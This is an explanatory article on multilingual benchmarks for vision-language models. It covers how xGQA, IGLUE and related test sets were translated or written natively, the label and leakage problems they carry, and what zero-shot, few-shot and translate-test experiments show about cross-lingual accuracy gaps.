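# Multilingual Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models and the Validity of Machine-Translated Test Sets

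## What a multilingual test of a vision-language model measures

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning system that takes images and text as input and produces text, a label or a score for how well the two match. People use these models to ask questions about photographs, search collections of pictures and get descriptions of scenes they cannot see. Researchers compare the models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers. A multilingual benchmark has items in several languages, and models usually do best in English.

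When a vision-language model scores lower in Tamil or German than in English, it is often unclear whether the cause is the model, the translation, or both, because most non-English test items were translated from English. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (Manea and Libovický, 2025) reviews 23 multilingual benchmarks and classes roughly two-thirds of them as translation-based.

Vision-language models differ in what they produce. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch, 2026) describes two types in current use. A dual encoder, such as CLIP, converts an image into one list of numbers and a text into another, and the similarity of the two lists is the match score. A decoder-only model, such as Gemma 3 or Qwen 2.5-VL, reads the image and the text and writes a reply. The multilingual benchmarks of 2021 and 2022 mostly tested an older type, which reads image and text together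 and picks a label from a fixed list. A program can check a label or a match score directly, but with a written reply it must first find the answer in the text.

### Four kinds of task

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a written question about an image. *xGQA* (Pfeiffer, Geigle and colleagues, 2021) is a VQA test in English and seven other languages. It includes yes-or-no questions ("Do you see any cats?"), open questions ("Who is wearing jeans?") and questions that offer two options ("Is it red or blue?"). The models in the paper choose from 1,853 possible answers and are scored on accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly.

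In image-text retrieval, the model gets a caption and must find the matching picture in a collection, or gets a picture and must find its caption. The usual score is Recall@1, the share of queries for which the model ranks the right candidate first. If a model ranks the right picture first for 800 of 2,000 captions, its Recall@1 is 40%. A right picture ranked second does not count. Manea and colleagues use a smaller version with two candidates. The two pictures differ in one edited object and the two captions in one keyword. The strictest score requires the model to match both captions to the right pictures and both pictures to the right captions.

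In visual entailment, a model must decide how a sentence relates to a picture. Given a photograph of a dog running on a beach, the picture entails "An animal is outdoors", contradicts "The dog is asleep" and is neutral toward "The dog is called Max". *IGLUE* (Bugliarello, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that combines all four kinds of task across 20 languages, uses these three labels.

The remaining task is true-or-false reasoning over a pair of images. *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures* (Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues, 2021) introduced MaRVL, a test of this kind in five languages. In one Swahili item, the statement is that one picture shows several people wearing handkerchiefs and the other shows a handkerchief but no people. The model must look at both pictures to see that this is false.

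Chance accuracy differs widely between these tasks. A model that cannot read the target language still gets about half of the true-or-false items and a third of the entailment items right by guessing. If it scores 73% on true-or-false items in English, as several models did in Liu and colleagues' study, its score can fall only about 23 points before reaching chance. Scores can fall much further on VQA with more than 1,800 possible answers, where chance accuracy is far lower. A 20-point drop would therefore leave that model near chance on true-or-false items but would be only a partial loss on VQA.

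### Four routes to a test item in another language

Suppose a photograph shows a boy holding a red baseball bat. The English question is "What color is the bat?" and the correct answer is "red". A researcher wants the same test in German.

One option is human translation. German has different words for a baseball bat and the animal, and a translator who has seen the photograph knows to write "Welche Farbe hat der Schläger?" For xGQA, Pfeiffer and colleagues hired university students to translate into their native languages, and a second native speaker made spot checks. Even a careful translator has to choose between acceptable words. "Schläger" also covers rackets and golf clubs, so "Baseballschläger" would be just as good, but it gives the model a more specific object to look for than the English question does.

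Machine translation is cheap and scales to many languages, and developers routinely use it to produce multilingual tests. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), which presents a family of small models, describes using GPT-4.1-mini to translate English vision tests into nine languages. In *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning*, Swastik R (2026) used a translation system to translate 980 English questions on mathematics, science and engineering into six Indian languages and left the output uncorrected. But a system that translates the text without seeing the picture can get an ambiguous word wrong. Given "What color is the bat?" for a picture of a red bat used in sport, it may well guess the right sense, but it may also return "Welche Farbe hat die Fledermaus?", which asks about the flying mammal. A model with perfect German would then reply that the picture shows no such animal and be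 marked wrong, because the expected answer is still "red".

Machine translation with human correction sits between these. A native speaker corrects the draft, for example by changing "Fledermaus" to "Schläger". How well this works depends on what the reviewer sees and is told to do. In *PaMuk-Bench*, Gheorghe, Popa and colleagues (2026) showed reviewers a relevant photograph where they had one, but told them to put fidelity to the English text ahead of correct usage in their own language. The researchers did this because human judgments about which images fit which prompts already existed for the English wording, and a freer translation would have made those judgments invalid.

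Correction may also cover only part of a set. People reviewed 49,505 of the 61,200 translations in PaMuk-Bench. For the other 11,695, three systems each translated the prompt once from English and once from a checked Romanian version, and the team accepted a translation if at least three of the six outputs agreed exactly. On a trial set of 200 French prompts, the translations chosen by this rule always matched the human translator's. The rule could still accept the wrong sense of "bat". Romanian has separate words for the two senses, so the three outputs from Romanian would probably be right, while the three from English might all name the animal. In a tie, the team took the version that included DeepL's translation from English, which would then be the wrong one. Human review also leaves some variation. When three Romanian reviewers corrected the same 100 prompts, any two of them produced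 identical text only 42% of the time on average, although the meanings were very close.

In native writing, speakers of a language write the test items in that language instead of translating them from English. A German speaker might choose a photograph of a six-year-old on the first day of school, holding the large paper cone of sweets that German children get that day, and ask "Welche Farbe hat die Schultüte?" For MaRVL, Liu and colleagues had native speakers name things common in their own surroundings, other native speakers find pictures of them, and hired linguists write the statements. A compromise is to keep the existing pictures and have speakers write new text about them, as Bugliarello and colleagues did for most of the languages in one of IGLUE's retrieval sets.

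How a test set is built determines what a researcher can compare. All forms of translation aim to produce a parallel benchmark, whose items differ only in language. Gheorghe and colleagues argue that without one, researchers cannot tell whether a drop in performance comes from the language or from different data. Manea and Libovický agree that translated sets allow direct comparison, but add that the translated text may represent the target language and its speakers poorly. Sets built around local content have the reverse problem, since their scores cannot be compared directly across languages.

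Tests for text-only models seem to have used untranslated material more often than tests for VLMs. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, sorted 2,024 papers and found that 61.4% used untranslated material, 13.2% used human translation, and most of the rest used automated tools. They counted non-English benchmarks broadly, so their figures are only loosely comparable with those from the survey of VLM benchmarks.

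### Two translations that run in opposite directions

The makers of a test set translate it once, before anyone runs a model, usually from English into the target language. Translate-test is a way of running a model. It machine-translates the target-language items into English and gives them to a model trained in English. Translating into English can introduce new errors. For example, translate-test might turn the German question "Welche Farbe hat der Schläger?" into "What color is the racket?" when the image shows a bat.

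A machine-translated test set is normally one that a machine has translated into the target language. However, the "machine-translated versions of the test sets" that Bugliarello and colleagues released with IGLUE are in English, for use in translate-test.

Translate-test is one of four common ways to transfer a skill from English to another language. All four involve fine-tuning, which is training an existing model further on examples of a particular task.

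| Approach | Task examples used in training | Test items as the model reads them |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot transfer | English only | Target language |
| Few-shot transfer | English, then a small number in the target language | Target language |
| Translate-train | English, plus machine translations of them into the target language | Target language |
| Translate-test | English only | Machine-translated into English |

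The terms "few-shot" and "zero-shot" can be misleading. In IGLUE, one "shot" of VQA is an image with all its questions, so 48 shots come to 1,490 questions. Gheorghe and colleagues call a model "zero-shot" when nobody has fine-tuned it on their benchmark's tasks in any language. Zero-shot transfer in the strict sense also requires that the model has seen no examples of the task in the target language, which an outsider cannot check for a commercial model whose training data are secret.

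In *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification*, a study of text-only models, Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues (2023) attribute all the accuracy lost under translate-test to the translation step and all the accuracy lost under zero-shot transfer to the multilingual model. That division works if the test items are sound, but if the items are machine-translated, translation errors lower zero-shot scores too. Artetxe and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark itself can differ between languages, but they did not measure this factor because they lacked data with both translated and original items. They also suggest that a text that is already a translation may be easier to translate than an original. If so, translate-test will look better on a translated benchmark, where the questions are translated back into English, than on questions that speakers wrote themselves.

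### The cross-lingual gap and what feeds it

The cross-lingual gap is a model's accuracy in English minus its accuracy in another language, in percentage points:

gap = accuracy in English − accuracy in the target language

In Swastik R's tests, GPT-4o scored 54.5% in English and averaged 43.2% across the six Indian languages, a gap of 11.3 points. Gemma 3-27B scored 51.8% and 42.0%, a gap of 9.8 points. Gemma has the smaller gap but is less accurate in the Indian languages, so a small gap doesn't prove that a model is good. The size of the gap also depends on the baseline language. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) tested text-only models, keeping the question and reference answer fixed and changing only the language of the passage. Averaged over 16 languages, answer quality fell by 0.077 relative to English but only 0.016 relative to Portuguese.

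The most obvious reason a model scores lower in one language than in another is that it has a weaker command of that language. Manea and colleagues note that FineWeb2, a large collection of web text, holds 6,400 gigabytes of Russian and 29 of Azerbaijani. The amount of FineWeb2 text in a language predicted a model's accuracy in it better than anything else they tried, with an average rank correlation of 0.56, and Azerbaijani came last.

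Translation can widen the gap through errors, which change the meaning, as "Fledermaus" did, or through artifacts, which keep the meaning but still change how a model behaves. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) showed with text-only models that translating the two sentences of an item separately can reduce the word overlap between them, which such models rely on heavily.

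If the items are not parallel, differences in content add to the score gap between languages. Liu and colleagues removed the language barrier by having the Mandarin part of MaRVL translated into English by hand, but their models still scored about 10 points below their usual English level. They attributed this to unfamiliar concepts in the pictures and statements.

The last two causes have little to do with the wording of the question. One is that English text often stays in the image when the question changes language. English words appear in the picture in 43.2% of Swastik R's items, so a Tamil question about a chart may depend on English labels. The other is that the scoring program may fail to read a correct answer. Swastik R's program looks for a Latin letter from A to D, so a model that gives its choice in Tamil script gets a zero for it.

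These causes may not all change the score in the same direction. The word "Baseballschläger", for example, makes the German question a little easier than the English one, which narrows the gap. Swastik R treats the measured drops as an upper bound on the effect of language alone, which is correct only if all the other causes lower the score.

The gap between a model's scores in two languages is not enough to identify its cause. For example, a model might answer 800 of 1,000 English questions correctly and 680 of the same questions in German, a gap of 12 points. At least two explanations are consistent with the German score of 68%. Perhaps every translation is perfect but the model's German is weak, and it fails on 120 questions that it could answer in English. Or perhaps its German is as good as its English, but the translation ruined 150 questions, including 120 that it had answered correctly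 in English.

Someone who reads both languages could check the items to find out whether translation errors or the model's weaker German caused the 12-point gap. If translation ruined 150 questions, deleting them from both versions leaves the model with 680 of 850 correct, or 80%, in both English and German. If the model's German is the cause, the checker finds nothing to delete and the gap remains.

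## How xGQA and IGLUE were built

The questions in xGQA come from *GQA*, an English VQA dataset whose questions Hudson and Manning (2019) generated with a program. Pfeiffer and colleagues had people translate a small part of GQA into seven languages, and Bugliarello and colleagues included those translations in IGLUE with four other test sets. Choices at each step affect what a score on these sets means.

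### GQA: questions from templates

GQA is built from scene graphs, which represent the contents of a picture as a network. Each object is a node, with a box that marks its position and usually one to three attributes, such as color or material. Links between nodes record relations such as "on", "eating" or "to the left of". The graph of a kitchen photograph might include a red apple, a white table and a link showing that the apple is on the table. The graphs came from Visual Genome, a collection in which people had described 113,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr and from COCO, a research collection of everyday scenes. The descriptions were in free text, so Hudson and Manning first converted them to a fixed vocabulary of 2,690 classes and removed links that looked wrong.

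Hudson and Manning used 524 templates, which are sentences with empty slots. They wrote 250 by hand and derived the other 274 from questions that people had written for an earlier VQA dataset. One template has the form "What TYPE is OBJECT, ATTRIBUTE or ALTERNATIVE?" For the kitchen picture, the program might fill it in as "What color is the apple on the table, red or green?" It takes "red" from the graph, stores it as the answer, and adds "green" as a wrong alternative. The program chooses wrong alternatives that are plausible but not too close to the truth, so it does not offer pink as the alternative to orange. It also skips questions that give away their own answer, such as "What color is the red apple?" Some questions take several steps to answer because the object slot can hold a long description, such as "the apple to the left of the white refrigerator".

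Each question also comes with a functional program, a list of the steps that lead to the answer. For "What color is the apple on the white table?" the steps are to find the tables, keep the white one, find the apple on it and read off its color. Hudson and Manning used these programs to sort the questions into groups, such as questions about what tables are made of. Most tables are wooden, so a model could answer "wood" without looking at the picture. The researchers therefore removed many of the questions with common answers until the answers in each group were more evenly spread. This and some further pruning cut the 22 million questions to a "balanced" set of 1.7 million.

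Balancing did not remove every clue. A model that read the questions without seeing the pictures still got 41.1% right, and a model that saw the pictures without the questions got 17.8%. A multilingual model that cannot read Korean is in roughly the same position as the picture-only model, so 18% is a more realistic floor for a Korean score on such questions than the fraction of a percent expected from picking at random among 1,800 answers. The ceiling is also below 100%, since the majority answer of five people was correct on 89.3% of a sample of 4,000 questions. Some of the errors must be careless answers, but others probably come from doubtful questions, which remain doubtful when translated faithfully.

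Template questions also differ from the questions people ask. When Hudson and Manning trained a model on GQA and tested it on the human-written questions of the earlier dataset, it scored 52.1%, against 68.3% for the same kind of model trained on human-written questions. With a gap of 16 points, GQA is at best a fair proxy for human questions, though Hudson and Manning took the result as evidence that it is a good one. Pfeiffer and colleagues are more cautious and say that the templates make it hard to predict performance on natural questions.

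### xGQA: 12,578 questions in seven more languages

Pfeiffer and colleagues chose GQA's balanced "test-dev" set because the answers to GQA's official test set are not public. The test-dev set has 12,578 questions about 398 images, and the questions average 8.5 words. They translated the questions into German, Portuguese, Russian, Indonesian, Bengali, Korean and Chinese, producing about 88,000 translated questions.

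The student translators were taking English-taught degrees in computer science or computational linguistics, and Pfeiffer and colleagues judged the questions simple enough for them. The second native speaker began spot checks only after all the translations were finished, and the description of these checks omits how many questions were checked and how many mistakes were found. The error rate of xGQA's translations is therefore unknown. Errors may also repeat across questions that share a template. If all 524 templates appear in the set, each accounts for about 24 questions on average, so a translator who chooses an awkward wording for one template is likely to use it many times.

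The seven languages come from four language families: Indo-European (German, Portuguese, Russian and Bengali), Austronesian (Indonesian), Koreanic (Korean) and Sino-Tibetan (Chinese). Pfeiffer and colleagues write that there are seven families, but their own list puts the first four languages in different branches of Indo-European. English is also Indo-European, so its relatives make up four-sevenths of the weight in an average over the seven languages.

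xGQA kept the answers in English, so models choose from a fixed list of GQA's English answers. For the question "Is it red or blue?", the correct class, "red", is one of the words in the question. In the German version, "Ist es rot oder blau?", the correct class is still "red", so the model has to connect "rot" with a class it learned only from English questions. This makes the German question harder even when the translation is perfect. Newer models that write their answers have a scoring problem instead, because a program that looks for "red" will reject "rot".

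For few-shot transfer, Pfeiffer and colleagues divided the 398 images into 300 for testing, 50 for development (choosing settings while building a model) and 48 for training. All questions about an image are in the same part, and each part has the same mix of question types. The training part comes in six sizes, from one image with 27 questions up to all 48 images.

IGLUE evaluates models only on the 300 test images, so that zero-shot and few-shot scores use the same questions. These images account for 9,666 of xGQA's 12,578 questions, so a score on the full set is not directly comparable with an IGLUE score. The 9,666 questions are also not independent, because each image has about 32 of them and a model that misreads an image will probably get several wrong.

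### The five sets in IGLUE

Bugliarello and colleagues wanted IGLUE to cover varied tasks and languages and to be usable by researchers with modest equipment. They set up the tasks so that most of the models they tested could train on any one dataset in under 12 hours on a single GPU. IGLUE covers 20 languages, including English, from 11 families and in 9 scripts. Ten of the languages are Indo-European, and the other ten each come from a different family. The script count treats Chinese characters and Japanese kanji as separate scripts.

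| Set | Task | Images from | Text in the target languages | Target languages | Test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XVNLI | Visual entailment | Flickr30K | Translated by people | Arabic, French, Russian, Spanish | 357 images, about 1,100 statements per language |
| xGQA | VQA | Visual Genome | Translated by people | Bengali, Chinese, German, Indonesian, Korean, Portuguese, Russian | 300 images, 9,666 questions per language |
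| MaRVL | True-or-false reasoning | Pictures chosen by native speakers | Written natively | Chinese, Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish | About 4,900 images and 5,700 items over all languages |
| xFlickr&CO | Image-text retrieval | Flickr30K and COCO | Written from the image, except half of the Japanese | Chinese, German, Indonesian, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish | 2,000 images, 2,000 captions per language |
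| WIT | Image-text retrieval | Wikipedia | Captions from Wikipedia | Arabic, Bulgarian, Danish, Estonian, Greek, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Turkish, Vietnamese | 570 to 1,000 pairs per language |

For MaRVL, Bugliarello and colleagues reused the native-speaker test set from Liu and colleagues and added few-shot training examples. Native speakers collected eight new pictures for each of ten concepts, and each sentence had to be true of two pairs of pictures and false of two other pairs. These examples exist only in Chinese, Indonesian and Turkish, because collecting them in Swahili and Tamil was too difficult.

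### XVNLI and the labels it inherited

XVNLI (Cross-lingual Visual Natural Language Inference) combines three earlier datasets. The oldest is SNLI, an English text-only set. Crowd workers read captions from Flickr30K, a collection of about 32,000 photographs of everyday activities, and for each caption wrote statements that it entails, contradicts or leaves open. In *Visual Entailment* (2019), researchers replaced each caption with the photograph it described and kept the statements and labels. In *Baselines and Test Data for Cross-Lingual Inference*, Agić and Schluter (2017) had experts translate the first 1,332 of SNLI's test pairs into Arabic, French, Russian and Spanish. Bugliarello and colleagues joined the photographs to the translated statements and kept all statements about one photograph in the same part of the data, so that no test photograph appears in training.

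Agić and Schluter also translated the same 1,332 pairs by machine, in an early direct comparison of machine and human translation of a test set. Their text-only systems scored 2.57 points lower on average on the machine-translated version, with a difference of about 1 point in French and Spanish and 7 points in Arabic, where the machine translation was worst. Anyone using only the machine-translated Arabic test would have mistaken those 7 points for a weakness of the system. The sentences are short photo captions, and Agić and Schluter expected longer text, such as news, to be harder to translate. Translation systems have improved a great deal since 2017, so the size of these differences is out of date.

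The translators confirmed that each label still held in the new language, but they judged the statement against the caption rather than the photograph. The photograph often shows details that the caption omits, and these can change the correct label. For example, given only the caption "A man is playing a guitar", the statement "The man is wearing a hat" is neutral. The photograph shows whether he is wearing one, so "neutral" is the wrong label once the photograph is included.

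Neutral labels are often wrong in SNLI-VE, which replaces the captions in SNLI with photographs. *e-SNLI-VE* (2020) reports two separate checks on random samples of 171 and 150 test items labelled neutral, and about 31% of the labels were wrong in each. In a later correction of the dataset for *e-ViL* (2021), new judgments changed 39% of the neutral labels to entailment or contradiction.

XVNLI probably still has SNLI-VE's uncorrected labels. Bugliarello and colleagues describe no relabelling, and XVNLI's three labels are equally common, as SNLI-VE's were before the correction but not after it. If a third of XVNLI's labels are neutral and 31% of those are wrong, about one label in ten is wrong, and a model that judged every photograph correctly would score about 90%. All five languages share the same wrong labels, so the errors should distort XVNLI's absolute scores more than the cross-lingual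 gap.

Correcting the labels would not settle every item, because people disagree about some of them. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had the same five people judge 225 SNLI statements labelled "neutral", first against the caption and then against the photograph. The majority label changed for 51.1% of the statements. This is not an error rate, because the researchers had deliberately picked two-thirds of the statements from those whose label the corrected dataset had changed. Although the photograph gave people more information, all five agreed on only 92 statements when they saw it, compared with 105 when they read the caption.

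### Captions written from the image

Bugliarello and colleagues built xFlickr&CO from 1,000 Flickr30K test images and 1,000 COCO test images. Models train on English Flickr30K captions, and the best models were already close to human performance on Flickr30K, so the COCO half makes the test harder. Retrieval is also slow, because the models in the study had to score each of the 2,000 images against each of the 2,000 captions. These four million pairs took about three hours of computing per language.

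Each image has one caption per language. For English, the researchers sampled one of the existing captions. For six other languages, they asked people to describe the picture without seeing an English caption, because they thought the English text would bias the description. Someone who sees only the picture chooses which details to mention and may describe the vegetables on a market stall, while a translator would repeat the English caption's mention of the customer's yellow jacket. The researchers limited captions to 40 characters in Chinese, 140 in Turkish and 100 in the other languages, and validators corrected errors and rewrote captions that were too short or too general. The German captions for the Flickr30K images came from an existing dataset, but German speakers had also written those from the images.

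*STAIR Captions* (Yoshikawa, Shigeto and Takeuchi, 2017), which introduced a Japanese caption dataset, raised a similar concern about translation. It compared a system trained to write Japanese captions directly with one that wrote English captions and passed them through Google Translate. The second system's captions contained word-for-word renderings, such as one that turned "a bunch of food" into the Japanese for "a bundle of food". The direct system scored 0.833 on CIDEr, a measure of how closely a caption matches captions written by people, and the translating system scored 0.324. Part of that difference comes from the test itself, because the same group of workers wrote both the reference captions and the direct system's training captions, under the same style rules. An acceptable translation in another style would also have lost points.

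Japanese is the exception in xFlickr&CO, because Japanese captions for both halves already existed. Bugliarello and colleagues note that the Japanese captions are translations from English, but this appears to be true of only half of them. The Flickr30K half comes from *A Visually-Grounded Parallel Corpus with Phrase-to-Region Linking* (2020), for which Nakayama, Tamura and Ninomiya hired a professional company to translate English captions. The translators had to look at the picture, which helped with ambiguous words. One caption mentions "a weird vehicle", for example, and Japanese has one word for an automobile and another for vehicles in general. The translators also had to keep in their translations the phrases that referred to parts of the picture wherever they could, so these captions repeat the English writer's choice of details.

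The COCO half of the Japanese captions in xFlickr&CO comes from STAIR Captions. About 2,100 workers wrote these captions from the images, and Yoshikawa and colleagues state that the workers did not refer to the English captions. A Japanese score on xFlickr&CO is therefore an average over translated and native captions. Comparing the two halves does not isolate the effect of translation on the score, because their photographs also differ.

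### Leakage in earlier retrieval sets

Bugliarello and colleagues collected new captions partly because several existing multilingual caption sets did not follow the standard division of COCO and Flickr30K into training and test images. In the Chinese version of COCO, 882 of the 1,000 test images are training images in other languages, and 148 of the training images belong to the standard test set. Researchers had already used this version to train and evaluate two of the multilingual models that IGLUE compares.

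XTD has the same problem. Bugliarello and colleagues compared it with COCO and found that 946 of its 1,000 test items came from COCO's training images and only 7 from the standard test images. *Towards Zero-shot Cross-lingual Image Retrieval* (Aggarwal, 2020) introduced XTD as a test of 1,000 COCO images with crowdsourced captions in seven languages. The follow-up, *Towards Zero-shot Cross-lingual Image Retrieval and Tagging* (2021), describes a version with ten languages other than English.

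Such an overlap is called leakage, because information from the test reaches the model during training. Suppose a model trains on the English COCO captions, including "A man rides a wave" for a photograph of a surfer. The test then gives the model a Turkish caption with the same meaning and asks for the matching photograph. The model has already learned which photograph goes with this meaning, so it only has to connect the Turkish sentence to the English one. It could do well without being able to match Turkish captions to new pictures. Such leakage would make the cross-lingual gap look smaller than it is.

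XTD is still usable for a model whose developers disclose that it never trained on COCO's training images. IGLUE's retrieval test has a similar weakness. Its images come from the standard test sets, which protects it only if developers follow the standard split between training and test images. The English captions for the test images have been on the web for years.

The other retrieval set in IGLUE is WIT (Wikipedia-based Image Text), which contains images and text from Wikipedia in 108 languages. WIT's official test set was not public, so *MURAL* (2021), which presents a retrieval model, took its test set from the training data. Any model trained on all of the public WIT data is therefore also trained on those test items. For IGLUE, Bugliarello and colleagues instead used test data from a public competition, which had always been separate from the training data. They found a few images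 that appeared in both, at most three in any language.

WIT's captions come from under the pictures in Wikipedia articles. They tend to name specific people, places and things and to use specialist terms, while Flickr30K captions describe ordinary scenes. Nobody translated WIT's captions for the benchmark, but some may be translations because Wikipedia's editors sometimes translate articles from other editions. Bugliarello and colleagues chose four national languages with few Wikipedia articles and six more that add variety or appear in IGLUE's other sets.

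### Which scores can be compared

A cross-lingual gap is measured from the English score, but the five sets differ in how comparable that score is to the scores in other languages. In XVNLI and xGQA, the items in other languages are translations of the English ones, so the sets are parallel. In xFlickr&CO, the images are the same in every language, but different people wrote the captions, and a vague caption is harder to match than a specific one. MaRVL has no English items, so its English score comes from NLVR2, a different dataset with different pictures. WIT's English captions are not parallel to the captions in other languages, and the number of candidates varies by language. The Greek test has 541 images and the Korean test 889, so picking the right image is easier in Greek for a model that knows both languages equally well.

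Researchers can compare tasks within one language only for some languages. Indonesian is in four of the five sets, and no other target language is in more than three. Ten of the 19 target languages are in just one, including Bengali (VQA), Swahili and Tamil (true-or-false reasoning) and Danish (retrieval from Wikipedia). Researchers therefore can't tell from IGLUE whether a model is better at Tamil than at Danish, because the scores come from different tasks. Bugliarello and colleagues took most of the languages from existing datasets, which had been made independently.

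IGLUE rejects a single average score on the grounds that its tasks are too different. Chance accuracy ranges from 1 in 2,000 on xFlickr&CO to 1 in 2 on MaRVL, so a 5-point gain means something different on each task. An average would also depend on which languages each task covers. Swahili, for example, would affect it only through MaRVL, and Danish only through WIT.

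## Transfer experiments on xGQA and IGLUE

The papers that introduced xGQA and IGLUE report experiments with the same design. The researchers took a model already trained on general text and captioned pictures, fine-tuned it on English examples of one task, and tested it in other languages. The experiments date from 2021 and 2022, and the models were weak by 2026 standards. They were much less accurate outside English, but machine-translating the questions into English recovered much of the lost accuracy.

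### The 38-point drop on xGQA

Pfeiffer and colleagues compared four models. M3P was pretrained on Wikipedia text in 50 languages and on English image captions in which a program had replaced some words with dictionary translations. The other three required less compute. Two added new languages to OSCAR+, an English vision-language model, and one added image input to mBERT, a multilingual text model. All four were trained on the task using only GQA's English questions.

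M3P answered 58.4% of the English questions correctly but only 20.4% on average in the other seven languages. The extended mBERT had the highest average in those languages, 23.3%. A version of OSCAR+ had the highest English score, 62.2%, but the lowest average in the others, 16.3%.

M3P got 16.9% in Korean and 15.8% in Bengali, no better than the 17.8% that Hudson and Manning's model got on GQA when it saw the pictures without the questions. Scores this low therefore can't distinguish a model with a little ability in Korean from one with none.

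Accuracy dropped especially sharply on questions that offer two options, such as "Is it red or blue?", which the models answered very well in English. Pfeiffer and colleagues concluded that under zero-shot transfer the models fail to connect a German word such as "rot" with the English answer "red".

Part of the 38 points came from how the researchers built and trained the models. When Bugliarello and colleagues retrained M3P with an extra layer before the answer list, its average over the seven languages rose from 20.4% to 30.4%, while its English score hardly changed. They also trained on a different selection of GQA questions, though they credit the extra layer with most of the improvement. They report a larger gain, but their average seems to include English.

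Nooralahzadeh and Sennrich (2023), in *Improving the Cross-Lingual Generalisation in Visual Question Answering*, went further with UC2, a multilingual model that had learned from machine-translated captions. They changed the training in three ways:

- They penalized a near miss, such as "man" for "skateboarder", less than a wild guess such as "car".
- They fixed about an eighth of the model's weights at zero, choosing the ones that mattered least for the task.
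- They replaced random words in the English questions with dictionary translations into the seven target languages.

UC2's average outside English rose from 29.1% to 42.2%, while its English score stayed at about 55%. This halved its cross-lingual gap, although the model was not trained on complete questions in any of the seven languages.

Nooralahzadeh and Sennrich also found that xGQA's scoring rejects some reasonable answers. The answer list has separate entries for "chair" and "chairs", and a model that picks the wrong one gets no credit. Most Chinese nouns have the same form in the singular and plural, so a Chinese question often doesn't show which to choose. Accepting synonyms, including these singular and plural forms, raised the average non-English score by 0.9 to 1.9 points for versions of UC2 and by 3.4 to 4.6 points for versions of M3P.

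### Zero-shot and translate-test scores on IGLUE

Bugliarello and colleagues tested four multilingual models both zero-shot and with translate-test, in which Google Translate translated the test items into English. They tested five English-only models with translate-test alone. The table shows the best score of any model in each condition, averaged over the target languages. The last two rows give Recall@1 and the others give accuracy.

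| Set | English | Zero-shot | Translate-test | Gap left after translate-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XVNLI | 77.5 | 62.1 | 73.9 | 3.6 |
| xGQA | 55.8 | 29.4 | 50.6 | 5.2 |
| MaRVL (English score from NLVR2) | 71.9 | 57.3 | 64.2 | 7.7 |
| xFlickr&CO, finding the caption | 40.9 | 17.9 | 37.5 | 3.4 |
| WIT, finding the picture | 20.1 | 9.2 | 16.3 | 3.8 |

Translate-test beat zero-shot transfer on all five sets, by about 7 points on MaRVL and WIT, 12 on XVNLI and roughly 20 on xGQA and xFlickr&CO. These gaps compare the best scores in each setting, which usually come from different models. On xGQA, ViLBERT scored highest in English, UC2 in zero-shot transfer and UNITER with translate-test. The pattern also holds for UC2 alone, which scored 55.2% in English, 29.4% in zero-shot transfer and 50.2% with translate-test.

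### Few-shot transfer and distance from English

A few examples in the target language helped on xGQA but on almost no other task. In Pfeiffer and colleagues' experiments, 48 images and their questions raised M3P's average by about 20 points, to 41.5%. In Bugliarello and colleagues' tests, the same examples raised UC2 from 29.4% to 43.0%, still 7 points below its translate-test score. UC2 gained only 1.6 points on XVNLI and 1.0 on MaRVL, where M3P lost 6.2 and fell back to chance. German and Japanese retrieval on xFlickr&CO improved noticeably only with thousands of examples.

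Bugliarello and colleagues think xGQA was the exception because its questions follow templates and its list of answers is long. With the examples, scores rose least on yes-or-no questions and most on questions with many possible answers, which suggests that the examples partly taught the models how to use the English answer list. The multilingual model mUNITER scored 3.1% on Bengali questions without any Bengali examples and 19.4% after training on one image with 27 questions. A model given only the pictures scores about as high, so mUNITER may have learned which answers are plausible without learning to read Bengali.

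Bugliarello and colleagues tested whether models transfer better to languages that resemble English. They measured typological similarity, meaning how many features of grammar and word structure a language shares with English. It correlated only weakly with zero-shot scores, and on MaRVL the correlation was negative. The number of Wikipedia articles in a language, a rough measure of how much text the models could learn from, was a somewhat better predictor.

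UC2's retrieval scores show why similarity to English predicts so little. Its Recall@1 for finding the image that matches a caption in xFlickr&CO was 31.6% in Mandarin, 28.6% in German and 24.3% in Japanese, but 16.0% in Spanish. Spanish is much closer to English than Mandarin or Japanese is, but UC2's developers had trained it on captions machine-translated into Czech, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, not Spanish. Correlations on MaRVL also mean little, because it has only five target languages and every zero-shot score was between 51% and 61%, where chance is 50%.

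### Why translate-test won

Suppose the German question is "Ist der Schläger rot oder blau?" and the picture shows a red bat. Under zero-shot transfer, the model has to recognize that "Schläger" and "rot" mean roughly the same as "bat" and "red", find the bat in the picture, identify its color, and choose "red" from the list of 1,842 English answers. Most of the multilingual models in IGLUE had learned about pictures mainly from English captions and about other languages from text without pictures, so they could connect "rot" to a red object only through the English word "red".

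Fine-tuning may weaken that link further, because training the model to answer English questions does nothing to preserve what it has learned about German. Pfeiffer and colleagues suspect that this damaged M3P. The extended mBERT, whose multilingual weights stayed fixed during fine-tuning, did better outside English.

With translate-test, Google Translate turns the question into "Is the bat red or blue?" before the model sees it. The model then gets the same kind of English question and the same answer list as in training. Google Translate was trained on far more bilingual text than any of these models, and xGQA's questions are short and simple, so it should have made few serious errors.

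For UC2, the two kinds of loss on xGQA were very different:

loss from reading the other languages directly = 55.2 − 29.4 = 25.8 points

loss from translating into English = 55.2 − 50.2 = 5.0 points

Translation therefore raised scores by 20.8 points, with the largest gains in the languages in which UC2 was weakest. UC2's zero-shot scores ranged from 20.0% in Bengali to 42.9% in German, but with translate-test the scores for all seven languages were between 48.3% and 52.6%.

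A translate-test score measures the model and the translator together. On xGQA, the five English-only models scored between 48.1% and 50.6% with translate-test, and the four multilingual models scored between 48.8% and 50.2%. Knowing other languages made almost no difference because the questions had already been translated into English. If a company plans to use the same translator with the model, 50% is a sensible estimate of how often its Bengali users will get the right answer, but it is not evidence that the model can read Bengali.

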